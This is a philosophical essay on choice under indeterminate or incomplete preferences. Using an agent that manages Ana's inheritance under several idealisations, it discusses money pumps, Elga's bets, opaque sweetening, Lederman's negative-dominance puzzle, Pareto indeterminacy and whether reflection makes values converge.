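Other theories change the logic of indeterminate claims. On gap theories these claims are neither true nor false, on glut theories they are both, and on degree theories they are partly true. Williams illustrates how the choice of theory can matter with a bower bird that values blue objects. The bird can get one blue object by pecking right or two borderline blue objects by pecking left. If it counts an object when it is true that the object is blue, pecking right is worth 1. Pecking left is worth 0 on a gap theory, 2 on a glut theory, and 1.2 on a degree theory if each object is blue to degree 0.6. The bird should therefore peck right on the gap theory and left on the other two. Williams doubts that this method extends naturally to cases like Ana's, where the indeterminacy lies in how to combine conflicting values.

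When it remains indeterminate what one ought to do, a gap theorist can say that an act is forbidden only if it is true that it is impermissible. A glut theorist can say that an act is allowed if it is true that it is permissible. Both rules would let the agent choose any of the three projects. But both are too lenient when someone has promised the bird something blue and can bring either a blue spoon or a borderline blue fork. The person should surely bring the spoon, but neither rule requires it.

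Ana's trust, which has a 0.8 chance of building the music school, presents the same problem because the philosopher Ana is indifferent between the trust and the bank, while the other two Anas prefer the trust. If these are the only options, choosing the trust is determinately permissible, but choosing the bank is permissible only on the philosophy idealisation. A gap or glut theorist would allow either choice.

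On degree theories, people should choose what is permissible to the highest degree. This rule handles both cases, favouring the spoon and the trust. Each of Ana's projects, however, is best on one of the three idealisations, so all are permissible to the same degree. These degrees also depend on how many similar childhoods a theorist counts, so adding a second childhood that puts the wetland first would make the wetland the only permitted choice.

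### Making up one's mind

Williams has another theory that keeps classical logic. It permits an agent to do anything that is not determinately impermissible, but requires the agent to make up its mind about the indeterminate question. Someone who funds the hospital for Ana would judge that the philosopher Ana speaks for her, and would have to act on that judgement in later choices too. This commitment is meant to prevent the losses that an agent can suffer by following different idealisations at different times.

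The judgement has no further grounds, so Williams has to explain why it is acceptable. He answers that nobody can condemn it while staying neutral. A critic who says the agent should have funded the music school has taken the city Ana's side, which is no better grounded. A neutral critic could condemn leaving the money in the bank or funding the clinic, since neither is best on any idealisation.

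Williams attributes the unease left by such a judgement to the unreliability of the process. The act itself can still be good, just as an unreliable coffee machine can make a good cup of coffee. A moral agent avoids unreliable processes where possible, so the agent brings the bird the spoon and would choose the trust over the bank.

An earlier version of the theory also specifies how to choose. Williams imagines Alpha, a selfish person about to enter a machine that will make it indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, is Alpha. Alpha can pay 100 dollars now so that Omega will receive thousands. If Alpha is Omega, investing is worth 100 and refusing 10; if not, investing is worth −100 and refusing −90. If Alpha had a known one-half chance of surviving, Alpha would average these values and invest. But because survival is indeterminate, Williams permits either choice and tells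 Alpha to choose at random, with chances that match the share of precise interpretations favouring each option.

For Ana, this would give each of the three projects a one-third chance. It would not let the agent leave the decision to a coin. A coin toss between the hospital and the wetland is worth (3.5, 4.5, 3.5), and every Ana prefers some project to that gamble. Williams accepts the odd consequence that choosing randomly can be permissible when choosing to toss a coin is not, even if both give the same chances of the same results. He explains this by saying that someone who chooses randomly still makes a judgement, whereas someone who tosses a coin is trying to avoid one.

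His defence of groundless judgements depends on the agent being unable to stay neutral. Alpha has to accept or refuse the offer, and nobody else can decide whether Alpha will survive. Ana's agent may be able to let Ana choose among the undominated projects. Her choice might be as arbitrary as the agent's, but she would be deciding about her own good. If the agent could have asked her but chose the hospital on the philosopher Ana's behalf, it was not forced to take a side.

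## Problems with risk and with sequences of choices

Suppose Ana's agent has settled on the hospital, worth (6, 2, 4). A conservation group offers the wetland in its place, and the agent agrees. A builder then offers the cheaper hospital, worth (5, 1, 3), in exchange for the wetland, and the agent agrees again. The agent now has an option that is worse than the original hospital by 1 on every idealisation.

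Neither swap breaks the rule of choosing an undominated option. The farm Ana prefers the wetland to the original hospital, and the city Ana prefers the cheaper hospital to the wetland. On a single menu of all three options, the rule would exclude the cheaper hospital. But the rule compares an option only with others available at the time, and the original hospital is no longer available by the second swap. Requiring each choice to be best on at least one idealisation doesn't help, because a different Ana can support each swap.

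Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump. A trader could repeat the two swaps with worse and worse hospitals and take up to 5 points from every Ana. The agent would refuse a hospital worth 6 points less than the original, because all three Anas would rather keep the wetland.

An agent with inertia leaves the default only for a determinate improvement, so it never loses in this way. The LessWrong essay *why not subagents* models such an agent as two people with different tastes in pizza, who swap their current pizza only if both prefer the new topping. The drawback is that the agent's choices depend on the default, as described earlier.

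### Remembering what one has turned down

A less restrictive repair forbids the agent from choosing an option that is determinately worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the hospital, the agent would have to refuse the cheaper hospital and keep the wetland. It could still exchange the wetland for the music school, which is not determinately worse than anything it has given up.

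The rule needs an exception for cases where it would prohibit every remaining option. Suppose the wetland becomes unavailable, leaving only the cheaper hospital and the bank. Both are determinately worse than the original hospital, so the rule prohibits both, but the agent should obviously take the cheaper hospital.

The rule can also miss losses that arise from several refusals together. The philosopher Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes two bets on whether some claim is true, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

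- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

A bookmaker offers a customer two bets on rain, first A and then immediately B. The customer knows that both offers are coming, learns nothing about the weather in between and cares only about money. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Someone with a single probability for rain will always want at least one of them, because A is attractive if that probability is below 60 per cent and B is attractive if it is above 40 per cent. But if the evidence supports any probability from 10 to 80 per cent, each bet is attractive on some of these probabilities and unattractive on others. A rule that makes each bet optional in such cases therefore lets the customer refuse both and give up a certain $5.

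Elga's puzzle concerns incomplete beliefs, but incomplete tastes can produce the same pattern. Suppose one deal is worth (−10, 15, 1) to the three Anas and a second is worth (15, −10, 1). Together they are worth (5, 5, 2), so refusing both is determinately worse than accepting both, even though neither deal alone is determinately better than nothing. To prevent this loss, the rule would have to count everything the agent could have gone on to obtain, including the pair of deals.

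### Elga's case against the replies

Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have a single probability for every claim. The corresponding conclusion about tastes would be that Ana's agent needs a single utility function. One can resist this conclusion by holding, as Isaac Levi did, that it is rational to refuse both bets. Levi thought that ruling this out would make people's judgments too rigid over time. Elga finds Levi's view implausible but admits he has no further argument against it.

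Another response is to act on the midpoint of the range, which is 45 per cent. The customer would then put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Elga objects that it is odd for evidence to support an exact price when it is too thin to support an exact probability. The same objection applies to averaging the three Anas' utilities.

Elga then considers three proposals that look beyond the single choice:

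- Narrowing: when people act, they discard the probabilities that did not support the act. Refusing bet A removes everything below 60 per cent, so they will accept bet B.
- Planning: people who refuse bet A form a plan to accept bet B, and follow it.
- Judging sequences: each refusal is permissible, but refusing both is not.

Elga objects that narrowing would make someone unsure about the weather confident of rain because they put on a poncho, even though choosing to wear one is no evidence of rain. His objection to the other two involves Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she is considering bet B after refusing bet A, and in another she is considering B without ever having been offered A. The money at stake and her beliefs about the rain are the same in both, so Elga thinks rationality cannot require her to accept B in only one of them. He thinks a rule against breaking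 plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors if Sally doesn't mind breaking her plans.

The same objection applies to having the agent remember what it has turned down. An agent that gave up the hospital for the wetland must refuse the cheaper hospital, while an agent that had the wetland from the start may accept it, even though Ana would get the same thing from accepting it in either case.

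This difference is easier to justify for someone who manages another person's money than for Sally. Ana's agent has to answer for everything it did with the inheritance. All three Anas have the same complaint if it began with the hospital and ended with the cheaper hospital, but only the farm Ana has a complaint if it began with the wetland. Elga could reply that the shared complaint is about the two swaps together and does not explain what is wrong with the second. But an agent can know in advance that, as long as a better course is open, a policy of remembering will never leave it with something determinately worse than what it gave up. That seems a good enough reason to adopt the policy.

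Elga's survey of rules was also incomplete. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he concedes that his argument fails against people who maximise their lowest expected utility and foresee their own later choices. Suppose the probability of rain could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who has accepted bet A will accept B too, because the two together guarantee $5, while A alone risks losing $10. Someone who has refused A will refuse B, because B alone also risks losing $10. A person who foresees this will accept both. The rule has its own oddities, such as sometimes requiring people to pay to avoid relevant information. For Ana, it would also require comparing one idealisation's utilities with another's.

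Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, likewise argues that an acceptable rule gives the right answer about the two bets, but constructs a more elaborate sequence that is harder to deal with. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, defends incomplete tastes in a similar way, using a choice between a scuba holiday and a safari to argue that people with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time. Bradley holds that the link between what people prefer and what they may choose is more complicated than most theories assume.

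### Keeping to one idealisation

Robert Williams faces this problem in his example of Alpha, the investor who may or may not be Omega. Suppose Alpha invests for Omega's benefit, and the broker then offers to cancel the investment and return half the money. Investing and then cancelling is worth 5 if Alpha is Omega and −95 if not. Refusing at the start would have been worth 10 or −90, which is better by 5 in both cases. If Alpha chose at random with even odds each time, he would invest and then cancel in a quarter of cases.

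Williams prevents it with a scoreboard that lists the remaining interpretations. Whenever the agent acts, it removes any on which the act was impermissible. In Ana's case, swapping the hospital for the wetland removes the city and philosopher Anas, leaving only the farm Ana, who refuses the cheaper hospital. If the agent had kept the original hospital, it would have removed only the farm Ana, and the city and philosopher Anas could still disagree about the music school.

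The scoreboard restricts later choices more than memory does. After the swap for the wetland, an agent that only remembered what it had turned down could still accept the music school. The scoreboard rules this out because the farm Ana values the music school at 1 and the wetland at 7. One close decision about a wetland could therefore give the farm Ana control of every later decision, even on unrelated matters, unless the theory specifies when to reset the scoreboard.

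Williams suggests two ways to understand the scoreboard. It may be mere bookkeeping, which leaves the agent as undecided as before. This avoids the problem with the poncho, because nobody's opinion about the facts changes. Alternatively, the agent may really make up its mind. Either way, the agent has to make the choice itself. Tossing a coin over the swap would not favour any interpretation, so the agent would have no basis for ruling one out and could still suffer the later loss.

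Elga raised a further difficulty, which Williams calls "Elga's puzzle." It is different from the one about the two bets. Suppose the broker offers Alpha a few dollars, worth 1 unit of utility, to wait five minutes before deciding. Waiting leaves all his options open, so Alpha should surely take the money. But Alpha knows he will later choose at random.

| Choice | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
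|---|---|---|
| Invest now | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse now | 10 | −90 |
| Wait, then choose at random | 56 | −94 |
| Wait, then choose what is best in that column | 101 | −89 |

If waiting leads to a random choice, it is best in neither column, so Williams's rule seems to forbid it. Williams finds two solutions satisfactory. The first is to identify the best complete plan under each interpretation, covering every situation that might arise. Both plans begin with waiting, so Alpha need not choose between them yet. The second is to treat the later decision as one in which Alpha makes up his mind rationally. Waiting is then evaluated under each interpretation as if he will later choose what is best under that interpretation, which gives the values in the last row. The drawback is that this treats the later choice as certain, although Alpha knows it will be random. Ana's agent needs some such solution,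 since it will often be able to wait and would otherwise have to refuse to do so even when paid.

### A bonus in one of two boxes

Risk raises problems even in a single choice. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers people who have no preference between two items and would still have none if either were slightly improved. Ana's agent is in this position with the hospital and the wetland.

Suppose the contracts to build them are in two closed boxes. A fair coin toss determined which contract went in which box, and a donor has added to one box a bonus worth half a point on every idealisation.

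| Coin | Box | Contents | City | Farm | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Plain | Hospital | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Heads | Bonus | Wetland and bonus | 1.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Tails | Plain | Wetland | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Tails | Bonus | Hospital and bonus | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Averaging over heads and tails for each Ana gives (3.5, 4.5, 3.5) for the plain box and (4, 5, 4) for the bonus box. The unanimity ordering therefore ranks the bonus box higher.

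Reasoning about each side of the coin separately gives a different result. If the coin landed heads, the choice is between the hospital and a slightly improved wetland. If it landed tails, the choice is between the wetland and a slightly improved hospital. Neither pair is ranked, so the agent knows that it would have no preference if it could see inside the boxes, and it seems free to take either. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield argues for this conclusion and accuses those who insist on the bonus of having an "expected-value fetish".

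However, the case for the bonus doesn't depend on averaging. A third box could contain the hospital and bonus on heads, and the wetland and bonus on tails. It is better than the plain box however the coin lands. It also offers the same chances of the same prizes as the bonus box, and which side of the coin goes with which prize doesn't seem to matter. Ralf Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) defends the principle behind this reasoning, that stochastic dominance should guide choices between lotteries even when some outcomes are not comparable.

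Judging from Ana's table, the opposing argument seems to go wrong by letting a different Ana judge each side of the coin. If the city Ana judges heads and the farm Ana judges tails, the plain box averages 6.5 and the bonus box only 2. But no admissible idealisation has the city Ana's values on heads and the farm Ana's on tails. Using ranges of utilities leads to the same mistake.

Hare set out a theory that permits such combinations, called deferentialism, but rejected it. In *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2024), Harvey Lederman points out that deferentialism would let someone who likes matchsticks turn down an even chance of gaining a hundred of them or losing one. Ryan Doody starts from Hare's case in *Hard Choices Made Harder* and shows that no decision theory can satisfy all of a handful of independently plausible constraints.

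### Gambles that are better than their prizes

Lederman presents a problem that remains even for people who take the bonus. Mira loves marbles and matchsticks but has no fixed rate of exchange between them. She has no preference between keeping her present collection and giving up two marbles for four matchsticks, or between keeping it and giving up two matchsticks for four marbles. We can write these trades as (4, −2) and (−2, 4), with matchsticks first. If someone offers her a coin toss between the two trades, should she prefer it to keeping what she has?

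Three principles bear on the answer:

- Unidimensional expectations: if a gamble can change only the number of matchsticks, or only the number of marbles, Mira is indifferent between it and its average result. This just says that she values each additional item equally and is neutral about risk.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third does not change how they compare.
- Negative dominance: if Mira prefers one gamble to another, she prefers some prize of the first to some prize of the second.

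Lederman shows that they conflict:

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks is as good as nothing, and so is the same gamble with marbles. By independence, a four-sided die that gives (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4) is also as good as nothing.
2. Add four marbles to the second result and four matchsticks to the fourth. The results are now (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, −4), and the improved die is better than nothing.
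3. Two of these results, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in matchsticks and average (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in marbles and average (4, −2). By independence, the improved die is therefore exactly as good as the coin toss between Mira's two trades.
4. So Mira must prefer the coin toss to what she has, although she doesn't prefer either trade. This violates negative dominance.

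Anyone with complete preferences satisfies negative dominance, because if no prize of one gamble is better than any prize of another, the worst prize of the second is at least as good as the best prize of the first. With incomplete preferences, the principle still seems hard to deny. If Mira doesn't enjoy tossing coins for its own sake, it is unclear why she should want a coin toss when she prefers neither result to what she has.

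Defenders of representing sets usually give up negative dominance, because the unanimity ordering satisfies independence. For example, neither the music school nor the wetland is determinately better than Ana's smaller clinic, worth (4, 3.5, 0.5), but an even chance of one or the other is determinately better than the clinic.

Lederman (2023) proves in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that very large sets can avoid the violation. The set of all utility functions that never fall as Mira gains marbles or matchsticks satisfies both independence and negative dominance. But some of these functions jump at a threshold, so the set no longer treats an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks as equal to no change.

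One can instead keep negative dominance and give up independence. Lederman shows that negative dominance is consistent with stochastic dominance and with valuing a gamble at its average whenever all its prizes are comparable with one another. On this theory, Mira may decline the coin toss between her two trades. Lederman is not convinced by this theory either, because nothing explains why independence should fail for someone who is neutral about risk. Theories of risk aversion also reject independence, but they usually permit risk aversion rather than require it.

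Supervaluation gives Ana's agent a better explanation than Mira has. The city Ana prefers the music school to the small clinic, and the other two Anas prefer the wetland to the small clinic. So on every idealisation, at least one of the two prizes is better than the small clinic, although it is indeterminate which one. Each Ana satisfies negative dominance, and the principle fails only for what is *determinately* better. Lederman sketches this kind of explanation and notes that it won't help people who think that neither of two options need be better, even indeterminately. The agent therefore still faces Mira's puzzle on Rabinowicz's reading of the set, on which neither preference is required.

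### Which problems belong to the ordering

An incomplete ordering does not by itself lead anyone into a money pump, because it does not specify what to do when options are unranked. The loss occurs only if the person also follows a rule that treats each choice in isolation. Inertia, memory and the scoreboard all avoid the original pair of swaps without changing any comparison in Ana's shared core.

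An agent with inertia can still miss out on a gain. Suppose the small clinic is the default and the agent will be offered either the music school or the wetland, with equal probability. The agent will refuse whichever it is offered. But before the offer comes, a policy of accepting is better than a policy of refusing on every idealisation.

No choice rule removes the conflict Lederman found, because his principles are about which gambles are better, not which ones an agent picks. The conflict arises for any incomplete ordering that leaves enough trade-offs open in both directions, whether or not the ordering comes from a set of utility functions. Likewise, the two ways of reasoning in Hare's case lead to different conclusions for any ordering that leaves two prizes unranked even when either is slightly improved.

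A choice rule can still make the failure of negative dominance look less strange. If the agent may choose any undominated option, it may pick the small clinic from a menu that also includes the music school and the wetland, but it must reject the clinic when the only alternative is a coin toss between those two. If the agent may choose only an option that is best on at least one idealisation, it must reject the clinic in both cases. But it may still choose the clinic when the music school or the wetland is the only alternative, and Lederman doubts that adding the other project to the menu should change that.

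Lederman takes the conflict as some, but not strong, evidence that preferences ought to be complete. He argues that it may be hard to say which of two casino gambles is worth more, but this casts no doubt on how we compare bundles of dollar bills. Similarly, a puzzle about gambles over hospitals and wetlands may reveal little about how hospitals compare with wetlands. Requiring completeness would not close the gaps in Ana's case anyway, because each of the three Anas already has complete preferences. The gaps exist because there are three of them.

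## How small the shared core can be

Ana's three idealisations agree on six of her ten comparisons, but a theorist may have to admit more than three. Suppose a fourth is admissible, in which Ana spent her youth touring with a band. This Ana thinks the government should pay for hospitals and wetlands, and she would rather keep the money than spend it on either. She values the hospital at −1, the music school at 3, the wetland at −2, speculation at −4 and the bank at 0. The table shows which of the six comparisons in the shared core remain when she is included.

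| Pair | City | Farm | Philosophy | Touring | Shared ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, bank | +6 | +2 | +4 | −1 | None |
| Wetland, bank | +1 | +7 | +3 | −2 | None |
| Hospital, speculation | +11 | +5 | +10 | +3 | Hospital higher |
| Music school, speculation | +13 | +4 | +5 | +7 | Music school higher |
| Wetland, speculation | +6 | +10 | +9 | +2 | Wetland higher |
| Bank, speculation | +5 | +3 | +6 | +4 | Bank higher |

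The other four pairs had no shared ranking before, and adding a member cannot create one. All four Anas therefore agree on only four of the ten comparisons, each of which ranks speculation below another option, so the only advice they all support is to avoid speculation.

No option on the list is now determinately better than the bank, so an agent with inertia will leave the money there permanently. Yet each of the four Anas prefers something on the list to the bank. The touring Ana would choose the music school, the philosopher Ana would choose the hospital or the wetland, and the other two prefer all three projects to the bank. A coin toss between the hospital and the music school is worth (7, 1.5, 1.5, 1), with the touring Ana's value last, so it is determinately better than the bank. An agent willing to gamble with Ana's money therefore has slightly more guidance than one who considers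 only sure options.

### Two illustrative calculations

Two simple calculations illustrate how fast a shared core could shrink as the set grows, though both rest on assumptions that a real person's idealisations are unlikely to meet.

Suppose the idealisations lean towards a common verdict on some pair of options. Each gives that verdict with probability p, independently of the others, and otherwise gives the opposite verdict. All k of them share the common verdict with probability pᵏ, and all share the opposite one with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that the pair has a shared ranking is therefore

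pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ

| Number of idealisations | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 3% | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | about 0% | 0.5% | 61% |

Fifty idealisations would almost never be unanimous on a moral question if each independently had a 90% chance of reaching a given verdict, even though most of us would call 90% agreement among people a consensus.

The other calculation concerns how far apart the idealisations are, not how many there are. Suppose options differ in only two quantities, such as health and nature, and each utility function gives each quantity a fixed weight. We can draw a function's weights as an arrow pointing in the direction that raises utility fastest, and a change from one option to another as a second arrow. The function favours the change if the angle between the arrows is less than 90 degrees and opposes it if the angle is greater.

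Now let the arrows of the representing set spread out by an angle θ on either side of a central direction. Every function favours a change that lies within 90° − θ of the centre, and every function opposes a change that lies within 90° − θ of the opposite direction. Together these two arcs cover 360° − 4θ of the circle. With θ in radians, the share of changes that the set ranks is

1 − 2θ/π

In the earlier example of plans that earn points for health and nature, the city Ana gave health a weight of 0.45 and the farm Ana gave it 0.38. Their arrows are about 8 degrees apart, so θ is about 4 degrees and they agree on 96 per cent of possible changes. If θ were 30 degrees, they would agree on 67 per cent, and at 90 degrees they would agree on none.

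The share of changes that the set ranks falls much faster when options differ in many ways. Suppose the set contains every direction within 10 degrees of the centre. It then ranks 89 per cent of changes in two dimensions, about 61 per cent in ten and about 8 per cent in a hundred. With a hundred features, a change picked at random improves some and worsens others, and the gains and losses nearly cancel, so a slight difference in the weights is enough to change which option ranks higher.

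This collapse requires idealisations that disagree in many different ways. Two idealisations whose arrows are 20 degrees apart agree on 89 per cent of changes, however many dimensions there are, because only the part of a change that lies in the plane of their arrows affects either verdict.

### Why idealisations and options are not random

All of Ana's idealisations start from the same woman, so their verdicts are not independent. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that something in the actual Ana, such as a dislike of waste, leads every idealisation to the common verdict on a pair. Otherwise, each idealisation is independently equally likely to give either verdict. Each still gives the common verdict with probability 0.9, as before, but the chance that all ten agree rises from about 35 per cent to about 80 per cent. For fifty idealisations, it is also about 80 per cent.

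The comparisons are also not independent of each other. All four that remain once the touring Ana is included hold because speculation ranks last in every column.

The changes people choose between are usually not random either. A builder who offers to improve the hospital's equipment has designed the offer to appeal to anyone who wants a hospital, so it is likely to be better on every idealisation. But people also discard the obviously bad options before they ask for help. If Ana's family had already ruled out speculation, her agent would face only the hospital, the music school, the wetland and the bank, and the four Anas agree on none of the six comparisons between them. An agent who handles only the hard cases will find the shared core less useful than a count of all possible pairs suggests.

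### When every allocation is optimal

Economists have studied how few comparisons unanimity may settle when a person's choices vary with the circumstances, or "frame", in which they are made. Mandler (2008), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, uses a slight variant of Bernheim and Rangel's relation. This variant ranks two options only if the person's choices between them do not conflict.

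One of Mandler's examples is the gap between what people will pay for something and what they will accept to give it up. Suppose Ann would pay at most $4 for a square metre of woodland but would not sell one she already owned for less than $10. At a price of $7, she keeps whichever she starts with, the money or the woodland. She has chosen each over the other, so the relation does not rank them. At any price between $4 and $10, neither buying nor selling makes her better off.

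For a given set of possessions, an ordinary consumer with a single utility function has only one price at which she would neither buy nor sell. At any other price, she would gain by trading a little. On a graph, the boundary of the bundles that are better for Ann than what she owns has a kink at her current bundle. An ordinary consumer's boundary is smooth except for an occasional kink, but Ann's has one almost wherever she starts.

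When several people share a fixed stock of goods, an allocation is Pareto optimal if no other allocation is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Suppose first that Ann values a square metre of woodland at exactly $6.00 and her neighbour Ben values it at exactly $6.10, however much they own. Both gain if Ann sells to Ben at $6.05, so an allocation is optimal only when Ann has no woodland left to sell or Ben has no money left to spend.

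Now suppose Ann's valuation varies with the frame from $5.90 to $6.10, and Ben's from $6.00 to $6.20. Ann will sell for no less than $6.10, but Ben will pay no more than $6.00. Ben will sell for no less than $6.20, but Ann will pay no more than $5.90. No trade makes both better off, however they divide the woodland, so every allocation is Pareto optimal even though each person's valuation varies by only 20 cents. Mandler (2014), in the published version of the paper, reports that a small diversity of preferences across frames can have this effect.

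Usually people's valuations also depend on how much they own, and the result is less extreme. With two ordinary consumers and two goods, the possible allocations fill a rectangle, and the optimal ones form only a curve through it. If Ann's and Ben's ranges overlap at some allocation, they still overlap after a small transfer from one person to the other, so the new allocation is also optimal. The optimal allocations therefore fill whole regions of the rectangle. Mandler proves that, in typical economies of this kind, the exceptions lie on the edges of these regions and take up no area.

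This makes Pareto optimality a poor guide to policy. Suppose smoke from Ben's bonfires begins to bother Ann a little. If the two ranges overlapped by a wide margin before, the original allocation will typically remain optimal, and the criterion gives the government no reason to respond, even though economics textbooks treat this as a standard case for a tax.

How much the set of optimal allocations grows depends on how many ways the frames disagree. In an example with many goods where each frame has its own utility function, the optimal allocations fill whole regions only if there are at least as many frames as goods. For a person whose impatience varies with the date of the choice, the disagreement adds only one dimension of possible prices, and the set of optimal allocations grows less.

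Ana's agent can face the same difficulty with only one person's welfare to consider. Suppose the agent can divide the inheritance between the hospital and the wetland in any proportion, and the value of each project rises in line with its share of the money. The city Ana always prefers a larger share for the hospital and the farm Ana a larger share for the wetland, so no division is determinately better than any other.

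Mandler compares the problem to that of governments, which never know people's preferences for certain. If a government refuses to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, it must look for changes that would harm nobody under any preferences people might have. Almost any policy counts as optimal by that standard. Mandler notes that the difficulty would disappear if economists could compare utilities across frames.

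### Evidence from people's actual choices

Unanimity settles more when applied to choices people have actually made. Bouacida and Martin (2021), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, applied Bernheim and Rangel's relation to an experiment in which 102 students chose between payment plans, and to ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone. Just over half the students and all the shoppers made choices that no single ranking could explain.

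Bouacida and Martin counted how many options on each menu the relation left as possible best choices. Among people with inconsistent choices, the average was 1.32 for the payment plans and 1.31 for the groceries, so the relation often picked out a single best option even for them. The grocery result is more impressive because the menus in the payment-plan experiment were smaller, so fewer options could have remained.

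An earlier version of *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* found that the relation gave no clear guidance about welfare for most of the hypothetical patterns of choice the paper considered, but gave precise guidance for most of the patterns people actually displayed. This bears directly on the calculations above, because people's inconsistencies are far from random.

These findings do not contradict Mandler's result, which is about small adjustments to an allocation, where a slight difference in valuation decides the verdict. The students chose between a few distinct plans. The data are also weak evidence about idealisations that differ as much as Ana's do, because a shopper who buys different brands in March and April has had the same childhood both times.

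### Order effects among philosophers

Direct evidence about idealisation is scarce, but some studies test whether knowledge and reflection make people's judgments less dependent on accidental factors, such as the order in which they encounter two cases. This order effect is a small instance of the order problem that Railton acknowledged.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants judged scenarios in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone acts. In one, a person can flip a switch to divert the boxcar onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In another, someone can save the five only by pushing a hiker into its path.

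Among all participants, 24 per cent of those who saw the switch first rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw the push first. People who had just condemned the push tended to judge the switch more harshly. The philosophers showed about the same shift as everyone else, and the order affected specialists in ethics no less. When the researchers combined the push with a version in which a trapdoor drops the victim, 26 per cent of the specialists rated the pair equally in one order and 56 per cent in the other.

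Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a safe programme that would certainly save some of the people at risk and a risky one that might save all of them or none. Among the philosophers, 79 per cent chose the risky programme when the description gave the number who would die, but only 32 per cent did when the same programmes were described by the number who would be saved. So at least 47 per cent of the philosophers would presumably have given different answers to the two descriptions. Two idealisations of such a person that differed only in which description she read first could disagree about what to do.

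Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait before answering. These participants spent about twice as long on the boxcar cases, but the effects of order and wording did not shrink. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a later guest post on Daily Nous, reports that further studies have confirmed the order effects in philosophers.

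However, participants in this experiment reflected for only a minute or two. Someone who spent years on these cases would consider them in every order and under every description, and the effects might cancel out. The evidence is also weaker for general principles than for particular cases. In a 2012 study by the same researchers, the order of the cases affected whether philosophers accepted the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the 2015 study it did not, with 59 per cent accepting the principle in one order and 62 per cent in the other. If a person's idealised preferences depend mainly on principles, these experiments may exaggerate how much those preferences would vary.

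### Would longer reflection bring views together?

Arguments about much longer reflection have to rely on theory. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that people's moral views would probably not converge even under good conditions. The essay is about convergence between different people, but most of its reasons apply equally to different idealisations of one person.

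People now widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these things are useful for almost any goal. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences both want to cure diseases. Once people have plenty of health and wealth, they will turn to what they value for its own sake, and the agreement may end. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might become a uniform state of bliss with hardly any preferences to satisfy.

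Present agreement may also reflect how little thinking people have done. Two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, with different starting points and methods. Anyone who treated all of these as admissible would have an enormous representing set, and each addition to it could remove comparisons from the shared core but never add any.

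Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that better information would end many disagreements, because people often disagree about facts rather than values. But they think ethics has many "free parameters" that neither facts nor logic would fix. Two people who both came to believe that only happiness matters would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. The choice of how to idealise someone adds more free parameters. If there are no objective moral facts, Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why different ways of reflecting should settle all these questions the same way.

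A LessWrong post, *CEV*, makes a similar point about Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, but they vote differently, and if each could redesign the universe, each might create a world the others would regard as hell. The post concludes that "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes", and suggests first finding what people have in common and then extrapolating it. One reply is that extrapolation would determine what people would want in particular situations they actually had to live in, rather than take their grand visions at face value. Another is that people have become more cooperative over time and might compromise more readily if they reflected for longer.

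Some people expect much more convergence. In *Dialogue*, a debate about whether there is a "natural abstraction" of good, one participant argues that the leading language models have recently grasped what it is to be good instead of merely mirroring human values. If capable minds tend to discover the same concept, Ana's idealisations might discover it too. But the models were trained on much of the same human writing, which may be the only reason they agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that minds with different starting points would agree.

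The case against convergence is also compatible with a small shared core. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to create a future that is nearly the best possible. They think that only a small range of futures qualifies, so a few remaining disagreements would be enough to miss it. A shared core requires much less agreement. Two idealisations can rank different futures first and still both rank those two futures above most alternatives. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two moral views whose lists of priorities both begin with curing easily treated diseases and ending extreme poverty, and diverge only further down.

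### Partial consensus

Carlsmith similarly thinks it unlikely that many of his own idealised selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible. They might disagree about what is most worth pursuing and still agree that torturing cats would be a mistake. He compares them to people who cannot agree on a voting procedure but may all reject one that would make everyone lose horribly. He suggests that someone who bases values on idealised preferences should perhaps tolerate a great deal of indeterminacy.

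Agreement about what to avoid is probably more common than agreement about what to pursue, because an outcome that destroys resources, health or knowledge is bad for people with many different goals. For example, speculation is likely to lose Ana's money, and all four Anas have some use for money.

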